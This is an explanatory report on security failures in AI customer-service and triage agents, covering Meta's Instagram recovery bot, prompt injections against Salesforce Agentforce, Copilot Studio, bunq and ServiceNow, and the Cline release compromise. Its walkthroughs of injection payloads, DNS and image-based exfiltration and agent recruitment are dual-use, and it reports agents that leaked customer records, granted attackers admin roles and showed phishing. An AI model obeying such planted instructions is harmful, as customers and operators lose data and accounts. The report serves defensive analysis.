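These measures could explain some of the later reports, since a real owner who faced the security check would also have been locked out. Other owners may have noticed only on 2 June that thieves had taken their accounts days earlier. The hackers' claims are weak evidence because the same channels were advertising stolen usernames. Meta most likely closed the main route on 31 May, though the public evidence does not rule out another route that stayed open a little longer.

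By 5 June, Meta had taken the faulty code out of use but had not yet put a working address check in its place. It said it would correct the check before relaunching the tool.

Meta also kept the shutdown narrow. According to Isaac and Tan, internal documents show that Meta decided to pause one experiment, called "IG Forgot Password Chat", and leave all products running. This fits the notice if High Touch Support and the experiment were the same tool, which seems likely. Meta told the attorneys general that it was reviewing similar recovery processes across its services, so it left those processes running while it checked them.

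### Whether the thieves tricked the model

Most early coverage blamed the chatbot. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* broke the story, and Krebs on Security described the instructions on Telegram as a way to trick the bot. Cybersecurity experts told Reuters that the attackers had persuaded the chatbot to reset credentials without checking identity, and called the attack prompt injection.

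Meta blamed the bug in the separate, ordinary code and wrote in its notice that the tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended". Stone told the New York Times that some internal checks had failed but that the AI agent was not the cause.

The published evidence fits Meta's explanation better. The message in the hackers' video was a short, polite request to link a new address. It included a false claim to own the account but no instruction to ignore any rules. A real owner who had lost access to an old mailbox might have written much the same thing. The term "prompt injection" fits such a message poorly, because Meta built the tool to help people who said they were locked out, and the model may have been working as intended.

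Meta had an interest in this conclusion because it had just introduced a customer service agent for other businesses, which would have been harder to sell if people thought Meta's own agent was easy to manipulate. But Meta made the statement in formal letters to state attorneys general, where a false account would carry legal risk, and it admitted to an elementary bug. Outsiders cannot settle the question without the tool's instructions and conversation logs.

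The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the thieves tricked the model, Meta could train it to refuse suspicious requests, rewrite its instructions, or add a filter. Each might make the attack less likely to succeed, but attackers can keep trying. Even if the model wrongly agreed to only one request in 1,000, and each attempt was independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the fault was a missing comparison between two addresses, a programmer can add it, and nothing an attacker writes in the chat will change the result.

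That comparison would have helped even if the press was right about the trick. A manipulated model could still have tried to send a link to a stranger's address, but the reset software would have blocked it. If Meta was right, making the model harder to manipulate would not have been enough, because an owner and a thief can type the same words and the conversation alone cannot distinguish them. Meta has promised to check the address before any reset begins. That is the right repair under either explanation, provided that thieves cannot first add their own address.

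Human support staff can make the same mistake. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as human employees and as vulnerable to persuasion. The Next Web's article mentions thieves who bribed telecoms employees to take over phone numbers, so its claim that a human agent would have verified the requester's identity is too confident.

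The larger difference is scale. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) points out that an automated system can repeat one error thousands of times before anyone notices. If all 20,225 cases were thefts, they averaged about 450 a day.

### Notices and lawsuits

Meta reported the breach to several state attorneys general, with 30 potentially affected users in Maine and 37 in Nebraska. According to Maine's listing, the date for formally notifying users was 19 June, nearly three weeks after the discovery, and Meta did not offer identity theft protection. Some victims had received security warnings and instructions to reset their passwords earlier in June.

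Lawyers soon began looking for clients, as Class Action U's *Meta Instagram AI Support Tool Data Breach* shows, but no lawsuit over the breach appears to have reached a court by early December 2026. Claimants might struggle to prove a loss because Meta does not know what the intruders read, though someone who lost a valuable username would have a clearer case.

In July 2026, Sara Isgur, a Facebook user in San Diego, sued Meta over a related problem. Her proposed class action, *Isgur v. Meta*, accuses the company of breach of contract over lost accounts and seeks damages and a court order restoring access.

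### When two programs disagree about the sender

In Meta's case, the check on the email address did not work. A support agent can also expose an account after an identity check works correctly, by opening the records of someone other than the verified person.

Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty company Intigriti, presented cases of this kind at the hacker conference DEF CON 34 in 2026. In *Hacking AI customer service agents*, Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) say the research earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends from bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws. The payments are good evidence that companies considered the flaws real. But the article describes successful attacks, not a representative sample of support agents, so it cannot show how common the flaws are.

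Some of these agents answered requests by email and used the sender's address to decide whose account to open. Email systems can authenticate a sender, but one message can contain more than one sender address. In the vulnerable systems, the authentication software checked one address and the agent looked up the account belonging to another. An attacker could therefore pass the check with their own address and receive someone else's data.

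A single address can cause the same problem. Mail software and account software follow different rules for reading unusual addresses, so they can match the same address to different people. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire point out that neither program is technically wrong. Testing each program separately could therefore miss the flaw, which appears only when a developer connects them.

Verification codes did not always solve the problem. One agent required a code sent to the account's email address before changing a phone number, and it limited the number of guesses. But it applied the limit to the address as the customer typed it, not to the account, so an attacker could get more guesses by typing the address differently.

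Automated phone lines were sometimes even weaker. Some relied on the caller's number, which a caller can fake. In one case, the researchers took over an account by guessing the last four digits of a Social Security number. Four digits have only 10,000 possible combinations, so asking for them offers little protection unless the company limits total guesses across chat, email and phone.

Attackers can forge staff approvals in a similar way. Some support software reconstructs a conversation from the messages quoted in a customer's email, but the customer can make up those quotations. In one example, the software displayed a forged quotation as a message from the company's support team, and the agent treated it as approval for a $4,200 refund. A company can prevent this by having its refund software check for approvals in a database that customers cannot write to.

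### Checking identity outside the conversation

These cases support the general rule that ordinary code, outside the conversation with the model, must check proof of identity. *Instagram’s AI support bot got talked into resetting strangers’ passwords* (2026), a post on the technology blog Borecraft, similarly recommends treating the agent as an untrusted caller because anyone who talks to it can influence its requests. The model can still identify that a customer needs a password reset and request one, but it should not decide whether the customer is entitled to it.

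A password reset could follow the rule like this:

1. The model passes the account name to the reset software, without choosing where the link will go.
2. The software sends the link to an address or device that was already on the account.
3. The customer opens the link and completes any second login check on a page that the model does not control.
4. The software records which account the customer has proved they own, and allows later actions in that session only on that account.

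The second step would have stopped the Instagram thefts as Meta describes them. The fourth addresses the flaw in the email agents, because the software would no longer look up the account from text the customer supplied. Changing an account's email address needs the same protection as resetting its password, since whoever controls the address can request a reset later.

The rule is hardest to apply to the people who most need account recovery. A customer who has lost both their phone and their mailbox cannot receive a link or a code. Refusing all such requests will lock out some real owners permanently, but accepting weaker proof will let in some thieves.

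Companies can reduce this conflict by asking for more evidence. Meta, for example, added an optional selfie video to its recovery process in 2025. The software can also notify every address and device already on the account, then wait several days before making the change, so that an owner who still has access can object. The delay would frustrate a real owner who is locked out, but many already wait weeks.

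Staff could then review the remaining difficult cases. In its March announcement, Meta said people would still play a key role in its most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Giving control of an account to somebody who cannot pass the usual checks is arguably just as serious. But users who lost their accounts in the spring told 404 Media they had no way to reach a human about the problem.

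## Customer records exposed through web forms, email and bank transfers

In 2025 and 2026, security companies demonstrated three indirect prompt injections. The attacker's text arrived through a sales form, an email and a bank transfer of €0.02, whereas the Instagram thieves typed their requests directly into Meta's support chat. None of the companies' reports describes a real theft.

### A sales form that anyone could fill in

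Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to store their customers' contact details and history. Its Agentforce platform lets these companies build AI agents that work with the stored records. Another feature, Web-to-Lead, adds a form to a public website. When anyone fills in the form, the software saves their answers in the CRM database as a lead, or potential customer.

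In July 2025, Noma Security discovered that a stranger could use this form to extract other people's records, and named the flaw ForcedLeak. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a forum repost of Noma's report. The researchers first looked for a field long enough for detailed instructions. The name, company and email fields held between 40 and 80 characters each, but the description field held 42,000, or roughly 7,000 English words.

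The text had no effect until an employee asked Agentforce about the lead. In Noma's test, a researcher playing the employee asked the agent to check the lead, answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. The agent fetched the record, so the stranger's text entered the model's input together with the employee's request. Along with some harmless questions, the text contained instructions to get the email addresses of the company's other leads and include them in a web request, which the agent did.

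Noma chose the employee's request so that the agent would process the text. Asking an agent to answer a lead's questions tells it to act on what the lead wrote, so the agent could hardly treat the whole record as data. A narrower request, such as one for the lead's phone number, might have had a different result. Noma's report gives no success rate for other requests, so the test shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would have worked.

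Noma also criticised the agent for answering a question about mixing colours, which had nothing to do with sales. The answer itself was harmless, but the lack of a limit on record access mattered more, because an agent handling one lead could read the email addresses of all the others.

### An expired domain that browsers still trusted

The agent had collected the addresses, but they were still inside Salesforce. Noma used an image to send them out. When a page containing an image appears, the browser requests the image from a server without the user clicking anything. The server's owner can read the full URL of that request, including any data in it.

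Websites can guard against such requests with a Content Security Policy, a list that tells the browser which domains it may load content from. Salesforce had such a policy, but one domain on its list had expired. Noma bought it for $5, and browsers then allowed image requests to Noma's server as if the domain still belonged to Salesforce. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* notes that a trusted domain would also have given a real attacker a good chance of going unnoticed.

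Noma wrote that extracting the data would have been impossible without getting around the policy. But the expired domain may not have been the only way to do that, because the published list also covered Amazon's general cloud service, where anyone can rent space. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, describes a similar weakness in an email assistant. Its policy allowed images from Google's document domain, which also hosts Google Forms, so a request to an approved domain could still deliver data to an attacker's form.

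### What Salesforce changed

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. The main repair came on 8 September, and Noma disclosed the flaw publicly on 25 September (Martin, 2025, *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*). Salesforce also regained control of the expired domain.

The main fix, Trusted URLs Enforcement, stops agents from sending output to web addresses outside an approved list. Administrators had to add every external domain their agents needed or risk disrupting the service, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce described the list as protection for data "after a successful prompt injection", so the company designed the fix expecting that some injections would still succeed.

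ForcedLeak has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale for software flaws. Dataconomy (2025) attributes this score to Noma, and Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* gives the original score as 9.1. Noma had an interest in a high score because it sells security for AI agents and had recently raised $100 million. But Salesforce confirmed that it had released patches, which is good evidence that the flaw was real.

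In August 2025, Salesforce also began requiring confirmation before its standard agents took certain actions, including changing a customer's contact details, cancelling an order and resetting a password. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* give prompt injection as the reason but do not mention ForcedLeak. The change better fits an attack described in *Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary of conference talks that month by the security company Zenity. In that attack, text from a public support form made Salesforce's Einstein assistant replace the email addresses in customers' contact records. The customers' mail would then have gone through the attacker's server. An employee who had to confirm each change could have stopped this, but confirmation would not have stopped ForcedLeak, because the agent only read records and displayed an image.

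### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes a "lethal trifecta" that makes such thefts possible: an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send that data to an attacker. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted text to make the agent send out the data. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

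Willison (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, called Noma's finding a classic case. The sales form supplied the untrusted text, the CRM database held the private data, and the image request was the channel for sending that data out. Trusted URLs Enforcement was meant to close that channel, but it didn't change the form or the agent's access to the database.

Willison found that vendors usually fix these flaws by closing the channel through which data leaks. This is probably the easiest choice commercially, because customers buy such an agent to read incoming leads and use the database. But an agent may have many such channels, and researchers soon found others in Agentforce.

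In April 2026, the security company Capsule published PipeLeak, an attack in which text from the same kind of form made an agent email out lead records. A list of approved web addresses does not control where an agent sends email. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that Salesforce has patched this flaw too. Capsule announced PipeLeak together with its public launch and $7 million in funding, according to Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026).

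Zenity then found a way around the approved list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* describes the attack, called SalesBleed, which again began with a Web-to-Lead form, this one containing a request for company names and the sizes of sales deals. The data left through the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to find a website's numerical address. A DNS lookup sends the site's name to a server that the domain's owner can control, so an attacker can put stolen data in the name and receive it even if the computer never visits the site.

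Zenity reported the gap in June 2026, about nine months after Trusted URLs Enforcement took effect. Salesforce fixed it on 18 August, and Zenity published the finding on 24 September. Within a year of Noma's announcement, researchers had published two more ways to get records out after an injection through the same form. Both later fixes may work well against the channels they address, but neither finding suggests that Salesforce had stopped agents from following instructions in a stranger's text.

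### A service agent that any email could start

ForcedLeak worked only if an employee asked the agent about the attacker's lead. An attack on an agent that starts work by itself doesn't need an employee's question, as Zenity had shown earlier in 2025 with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents.

Microsoft had promoted a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey built on the platform. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) describes it as one of Microsoft's examples of automating tasks without a human in the loop. Zenity built a simplified copy of the agent instead of attacking McKinsey's own. It connected the copy to a Salesforce database and let any incoming email start it. The copy could look up customers in the database to add missing details to a request before forwarding it to the right employee.

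Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack in three stages:

1. The researchers emailed the agent and got it to reveal the names of its files and tools.
2. They asked it to email them a file listing the employees responsible for customer accounts. The file in the copy had only about ten rows, but Zenity estimated that an agent could leak about 100 rows at a time.
3. They told it to fetch customer records with its Salesforce tool and send them by email. It returned dozens of complete records, as many as would fit in one message.

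The copy had all three parts of the trifecta: strangers could write to it, it could read customer records, and it could email the results to an outside address. An attacker would also quickly see whether each attempt had worked and could adjust the next one. Someone attacking through a sales form may wait days for an employee to open the lead, and may never learn why an attempt failed.

Zenity reported the problem on 21 February 2025, and Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April. Microsoft classified the flaw as critical and paid Zenity $8,000, which is evidence beyond Zenity's own account that the flaw was serious. However, the demonstration gives little indication of how many companies were exposed. Zenity found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet, but that count covers agents that strangers could find, whether or not they would have leaked records.

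Part of the problem was how the operator had set up the agent. In a later description of its protection product for Copilot Studio, Zenity calls its demonstration agent "misconfigured" because it gave anonymous users access to privileged functions. Zenity had based that agent on McKinsey's design, which it says also accepted any email. A platform company can patch its software, but it can't easily decide for each customer who should be able to start an agent or which records the agent needs.

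Microsoft did not explain its fix, but the particular text that Zenity had used no longer worked. From its own tests, Zenity concluded that the fix was mainly a classifier, a program that looks for prompt injections and blocks them before they reach the agent. If so, the fix left the whole trifecta in place, because the agent could still read strangers' emails, search the customer database and send replies.

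Zenity argued that attackers would find other wording. It has a commercial reason to say so, but a later finding supports it. In April 2026, alongside PipeLeak, Capsule published ShareLeak, an attack in which text from a Microsoft SharePoint form made a Copilot Studio agent email customer data to an attacker. According to a CSO Online article copied on longform.social, the data got out even when Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour as suspicious. Such a warning can prevent a leak only if other software or a person acts on it before the agent sends the data.

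Descriptions of a flaw from the people who found it also need checking. Capsule's launch announcement called ShareLeak critical, but Microsoft scored it 7.5 out of 10, and only scores of 9 or more count as critical on the standard scale.

Willison is also sceptical of filters, and says a product advertised as catching 95% of attacks would get a failing grade in web security. An attacker can quickly try new wordings against an agent that answers email within seconds. A filter is more useful where attempts take a lot of time or money, or where someone investigates the first few it blocks.

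### A two-cent transfer to a bank customer

In the third demonstration, the attacker's text reached a customer's assistant rather than an employee's. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test at bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers. They published the article for Blue41, a company that monitors the behaviour of AI agents.

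The researchers sent €0.02 to a customer's account and put their text in the payment description, where a payer might normally write an invoice number. When the customer asked the assistant in the bank's app for an overview of recent transactions, the software fetched the payments and put their descriptions into the model's input. The assistant responded with a phishing message that appeared to come from the bank and asked the customer to prove their identity again.

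This message could be more convincing than an ordinary phishing email because it appeared in the bank's own app and could mention real transactions. Sending 10,000 such transfers would also be cheap, at €200 before any fees. An attacker would still need the customers' account numbers, and each transfer would leave a record of the account that sent it. Customers who never asked the assistant about their payments would not see the message.

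The bank already had filters against prompt injection. In an example from Vissers and Van hamme, a filter identified a crude injection with high confidence, but a more careful text was hard to tell from an ordinary payment description. The careful text was dangerous only when combined with the customer's question and the assistant's answer, so a filter that examined only the description had little to detect.

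The demonstration ended with the phishing message, and the researchers did not copy any records out of the bank. The attack still fits the trifecta fairly well. The assistant had access to the customer's transactions, the payment description was untrusted text, and Willison counts a link that a user might click as a way to send data out. But the attack also depended on the customer believing the message, which neither of the other two attacks required.

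An agent can also cause losses without sending any data out. In one of Zenity's demonstrations in *Pwn the Enterprise*, a user asked Google's Gemini for a supplier's bank details and received the attacker's details instead. A user who relied on that answer would have paid the attacker, even if the assistant could not send data out. Checking for the trifecta can therefore find agents that could leak data, but an agent without all three parts may still mislead its user.

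Blue41 and bunq discussed several fixes: giving the assistant fewer transaction fields, separating data from instructions, restricting links, and monitoring for unusual answers. Vissers and Van hamme say that they and the bank confirmed that the measures bunq adopted solved the problem. They don't say which measures bunq adopted, so it is unclear which part of the trifecta, if any, the fix removed.

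Blue41 also published a version of the account that does not name the bank. In it, Blue41 recommends limiting what an assistant can output and monitoring its behavior, then offers its own monitoring service. Monitoring could detect an attack that uses new wording, for example if an assistant suddenly starts adding outside links to its answers. But unless the monitoring service can also block the answer, the first customer may see the phishing message before anyone responds.

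### Which part to remove

The repairs addressed different parts of the problem:

| Demonstration | Untrusted text | Private data | Channel to the outside | Repair | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Sales form | CRM records | Image request | Limited web addresses to an approved list | Strangers' text and access to records |
| Copilot Studio test | Email | CRM records and a staff file | Email | Probably a filter | All three parts |
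| bunq | Payment description | The customer's transactions | Possible link in a phishing message | Not published | Unknown |

Triage systems can rarely avoid untrusted text, because their purpose is to read messages from strangers, but companies can sometimes limit how much of it they read. Zenity recommends that an agent monitoring a mailbox respond only to specified senders, which could work for an internal helpdesk but not for a service that any customer may contact. A banking assistant could total a month's spending without reading payment descriptions, though it would need them if the customer asked what a payment was for.

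The outside channel is easier to close when the agent doesn't need to write to strangers. An agent that sorts leads for a sales team could have no email tool and display its results as plain text, without images or links. A customer-service agent that answers emails has to keep its channel open to reply to senders.

The most promising restriction for such an agent is on its access to private data. If the ForcedLeak agent had been able to retrieve only the lead in question, the attacker could have extracted little beyond what they had typed into the form. Likewise, an email agent limited to a verified sender's own records would have had no other customer's data to send. Noma listed insufficient limits on queries among the causes of ForcedLeak, but the fix Salesforce announced dealt with outgoing web addresses.

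This restriction stops the agent from comparing one lead with others, which a salesperson may want it to do. The company could allow such comparisons in a separate session without free text from the form. The limit on records also has to cover everything the agent can reach indirectly, including through other agents it can call.

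## How a ServiceNow ticket could turn one agent against other records

An agent with little access can still reach confidential records if it can call on an agent with more access. In November 2025, the software security company AppOmni published a test of this on ServiceNow, a platform that large organisations use to run their helpdesks and other internal services. In the test, a user who could only file tickets submitted one, and when an administrator asked an agent to categorise it, the user obtained the text of someone else's ticket.

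### Two tickets and two agents

Now Assist is ServiceNow's set of generative AI features. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, published two of the agents that came with it to a chat that only an administrator could use. One agent read incident tickets to categorise and summarise them. The other, the Record Management agent, could read, create and update tickets and other task records.

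Costello also created an ordinary account that could file tickets but not read other people's. ServiceNow's access control lists, the rules on which users may open which records, kept this account out of a confidential ticket. The attack went as follows:

1. The ordinary user filed a new ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it.
2. The administrator asked the categorising agent to process the new ticket.
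3. The agent followed the instructions, which were to copy the confidential ticket's description into the new ticket. It could not make the change itself, so it recruited the Record Management agent.
4. The Record Management agent read the confidential ticket and wrote its text into the new one.
5. The ordinary user opened their own ticket and read the text.

The attacker's own ticket served as the outward channel of the lethal trifecta. Because the data never left ServiceNow, a list of approved web addresses like Salesforce's would not have helped.

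AppOmni calls this a second-order prompt injection, meaning an indirect injection stored in a record that an agent later reads for another user. ForcedLeak also worked this way, but its agent already had access to the other records, whereas the ServiceNow agent that read the text had to recruit another agent to change a record. The possible harm therefore depended on the tools of every agent it could recruit. In further tests, Costello got agents to give an attacker's account the administrator role and, on a system with outgoing email, to send out the contents of records.

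ServiceNow's filter against prompt injection was on throughout, but AppOmni does not report whether it was set to block suspected attacks or only log them, which weakens the evidence against the filter. In July 2025, ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* described a filter that logged suspected attacks and blocked them only if an administrator chose that option. By March 2026, ServiceNow listed blocking as the default for most built-in features, although its *Now Assist Guardian*, updated the same day, still gave logging as the default and warned that the filter may miss some attempts.

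### Three default settings

The recruitment relied on agent discovery, a feature that lets Now Assist agents find and call one another without an administrator linking them in a workflow. A component called the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable agent for a task, and another component hands over the work. AppOmni found that discovery depended on three settings, all of which allowed it by default:

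- **The model supports discovery.** Customers could choose between ServiceNow's own model and one from OpenAI supplied through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Both supported it.
- **The agents are in the same team.** ServiceNow automatically grouped agents into a team when an administrator published them to the same chat assistant.
- **The agents are discoverable.** ServiceNow marked each agent as discoverable on publication.

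Changing any one of these three defaults would have stopped the first agent from finding the second. According to AppOmni, such attacks also succeed only if the agents' tools can run without a person's approval, which is set separately for each tool.

### Why the agents had the administrator's rights

Both agents ran with the rights of the administrator who started the conversation. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* had described this as the default in September 2025, two months before AppOmni's post. An administrator could instead give an agent its own account with a fixed set of roles.

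The default is sensible when the person asking is the only source of instructions. An employee who may not open the payroll records cannot get them by asking an agent, because the agent has no more access than the employee does. But the default bases access only on who started the agent, and in AppOmni's test the harmful instructions came from the author of the ticket. Once the ticket's text and the administrator's request were in the same model input, the access software had no way to determine which of them had led to an action. It correctly allowed the administrator's agent to open a ticket that the administrator was allowed to open.

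Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its authority to do something they aren't permitted to do themselves. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) introduced the term with a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a computing company. The company's compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it even though the user had no permission to change that file.

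Hardy concluded that systems needed capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have given it one for the billing file. Under the same design, a triage agent would start with access to only one ticket.

Running the agent with the ticket author's rights would also have stopped the copying, since the author could not read the confidential ticket. But the agent would then be unable to do many helpdesk tasks, such as comparing a new fault with other people's reports or reading internal notes about it.

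### Whether the behaviour was a flaw

Costello reported the behaviour to ServiceNow before publishing, and the company replied that the system was working as designed. ServiceNow clarified its documentation and, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, emailed customers about the risk. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reported that the company planned no other changes.

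In a statement quoted by The Hacker News, Costello said that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain default options. He disagreed with those defaults, telling AdExchanger that communication between agents should be off until a customer turns it on.

ServiceNow's position has some merit. Discovery lets a company combine many specialised agents for larger jobs, instead of relying on one agent that does everything moderately well. The access rules worked as documented, and customers could change every setting involved.

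But customers can accept a risk only if they know about it. AppOmni says that users often do not realise that ServiceNow has grouped their agents, and that most administrators do not know the components behind discovery exist. AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, so it benefits if customers worry about these settings. The case for making discovery opt-in is still stronger, because companies that want the feature would have to turn it on only once, while the current default may expose companies that have never heard of it. ServiceNow already requires opt-in for outside agents in at least one case. Its *Skill discovery AI agent* describes a built-in agent that third-party agents cannot use unless an administrator allows it.

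An opt-in default would not protect companies that turn discovery on. They would still need to limit what a recruited agent can do.

### The defaults in 2026

Discovery was still on by default when AdExchanger reported on it in early 2026, and probably still is. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI Agents release notes* for March 2026 list several new access controls but no change to discovery.

Administrators can turn off discovery for each agent with the "Discoverable" switch described in ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer*, but this also stops the chat assistant from starting that agent in response to a user's request. A broader setting, described in ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference*, makes the assistant answer questions without using any agents.

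ServiceNow has tightened two related defaults. The first controls who may start an agent. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, updated in September 2026, explains that nobody can start an agent on a new installation until an administrator grants access. Customers who upgrade an older installation have to opt in to this rule. This rule would not have prevented the attack in AppOmni's test, because the administrator in that test was entitled to use both agents.

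The second and more relevant change, role masking, limits an agent to roles that the person who started it holds and that are also on a list approved for that agent. If an administrator with roles A, B and C starts an agent whose list contains B and D, the agent runs with only B. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, wrote that role masking became a required setting in the December 2025 release, the month after AppOmni's post. ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* says that administrators can override the requirement by allowing all roles, though the company advises against it.

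If the approved list leaves out the administrator role, role masking should prevent the worst result in AppOmni's tests, in which an agent made the attacker an administrator. The mask only limits the kinds of record an agent can open, so it might not prevent the copying of the confidential record. That record was an incident ticket, and a helpdesk agent needs a role that can read incident tickets.

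### Requiring approval and separating agents

AppOmni's main recommendation is supervised execution, in which a tool waits for a person's input before it acts. It advises this for any tool that can create, read, update or delete records, or send email. ServiceNow's *Add a record operation to an AI agent* lists supervised and autonomous as the two execution modes for each tool. Customers also need to check a system property, off by default, that when turned on makes tools run autonomously even if an administrator has marked them as supervised.

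With supervision, the administrator in the test could have noticed that a request to categorise one ticket had led to a proposal to copy text from another. But the administrator would have had to read the proposed change, because an update to the new ticket would not be suspicious in itself.

Costello told AdExchanger that putting a person in the loop was the only way to fix the problem, but acknowledged that this would undercut the automation. Approvals take staff time, and people who approve many routine requests may stop reading them. If a workflow starts automatically at night, there may be nobody available to approve its actions.

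Supervising fewer tools would reduce this burden. In the ticket attack, the agent leaked the confidential text by writing it where the attacker could see it. If the agent had only read the text and shown it to the administrator, it would have disclosed only what the administrator could already open. A company could therefore let agents read records without approval but require it for sending emails and changing free text. Agents could still set a ticket's category from a fixed list automatically, because it would be hard to leak another person's record through a category.

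AppOmni's other main recommendation is to put agents in separate teams, which protects records without relying on a person to pay attention. If the categorising agent's team contains only agents for that task, the categorising agent cannot recruit one that rewrites records, whatever the ticket contains. An administrator can keep agents apart by publishing them to different assistants. ServiceNow's *Select channels and status for an AI agent* includes a step for choosing which assistants may start each agent.

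Separating agents into teams removes some of the flexibility that discovery was meant to provide. A request that crosses two teams will stop halfway, and the user will have to start the second part themselves or wait for an administrator to build a fixed workflow. The separation can also weaken over time, because a new agent published to an existing assistant joins that assistant's team by default. AppOmni points out that a manipulated agent can still do anything the other agents left on its team can do. Even on a team by itself, the categorising agent could put an urgent ticket in the wrong category.

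For ticket triage, separate agent teams are probably the better first step. The company loses little, because categorising a ticket rarely requires help from an agent that can edit arbitrary records. Approval is more useful for agents whose ordinary work includes powerful actions, because separation cannot remove those actions.

### BodySnatcher and the false administrator

Supervised execution also depends on the person giving approval being who they appear to be. In January 2026, AppOmni disclosed another ServiceNow flaw, BodySnatcher, that let an outsider impersonate an administrator and then approve the agent's actions.

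ServiceNow lets outside chat programs such as Slack pass messages to its chatbot, Virtual Agent. When ServiceNow extended this connection to AI agents, it made two mistakes in checking identity. It used the same secret to authenticate outside programs for every customer, so anyone who learned the secret could connect to any company using the feature. The software then matched the sender to a ServiceNow account by email address, without asking for a password or a second login check.

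Impersonation alone did limited damage, because an attacker could message support staff under an administrator's name but the reply went to an address the attacker did not control. The danger came from an internal workflow that could start any active agent, including agents the customer had never published to a chat. These included the Record Management agent, which had the same identifier at every company. Posing as an administrator, Costello told it to create a new user with the administrator role. He then reset the new account's password and logged in.

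The agent's record-creating tool was in supervised mode, so the agent asked for confirmation before each of the two changes. Costello never saw the requests because its replies went elsewhere. He waited a few seconds each time and sent a confirmation, again posing as the administrator.

The model received a plain request from what the software had identified as an administrator. Willing (2026) notes in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* that the attack required no clever prompt injection. A model that resisted every injection would still have created the account. As with Meta's password resets, the missing protection was an identity check in ordinary software. AppOmni says that a second login check when linking the accounts would have stopped the attack at the start.

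ServiceNow treated this finding very differently from the first. AppOmni reported it on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the shared credentials and removing the Record Management agent. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official record of the flaw, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. ServiceNow said in January that it knew of no attacks that used the flaw against customers.

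AdExchanger contrasts the quick repair of BodySnatcher with the company's decision to leave discovery on. The responses differed partly because BodySnatcher had a clear fix that didn't remove anything legitimate users needed. Discovery has no similar fix, because its purpose is to let one agent recruit another.

The Record Management agent, which has been removed, also copied the confidential ticket in AppOmni's other test, but customers can still build equally powerful agents. AppOmni recommends reviewing new agents before use and disabling any that nobody needs, since an attacker using BodySnatcher could start any active agent. ServiceNow's defaults make this harder, because some agents now turn on automatically when a new customer installs a Now Assist product, according to its *Now Assist skills, agents, and agentic workflows on by default*, updated in June 2026.

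## How Cline's bug-report triage exposed its release credentials

Software projects also use language models to sort bug reports, often inside the same automated system that builds and publishes their releases. In February 2026, an intruder published an unauthorised release of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, using a credential probably obtained through an agent that read bug reports. The agent had little authority of its own, as in the ServiceNow test, but it reached a more powerful program through shared storage.

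### An agent that anyone could start

Cline's developers keep its source code in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing and developing code. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue (a bug report or request) there. GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, runs a workflow (a fixed series of steps on a temporary computer) when something happens in the repository. Developers use workflows to test and build their code and publish releases.

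On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow that started an agent whenever somebody opened an issue. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.5 through Claude Code Action, Anthropic's software for using its coding agent in GitHub workflows. Cline wanted the agent to give each report a first response and save the maintainers time. By default, Claude Code Action responds only to people with permission to change the repository's code. Cline turned this restriction off, presumably because most bug reports come from outsiders.

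The agent could read, write and edit files, search the web, and run any command on the temporary computer. It didn't need to run arbitrary commands to read a report, perhaps look for the fault in the code, and add a label. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, described it in *Clinejection* on his blog, adnanthekhan. He advised Cline to let the agent only read files and use the few GitHub commands it needed.

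### From an issue's title to the release credentials

The path Khan found had five steps:

1. The workflow inserted the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt.
2. A misleading title could get the agent to install a software package chosen by the attacker. Packages can run a set-up script during installation, so the attacker's code would start before the model had a chance to inspect it.
3. That code could write to a cache, where the repository's workflows keep downloaded components to save time. It could push out the genuine components and leave altered ones in their place.
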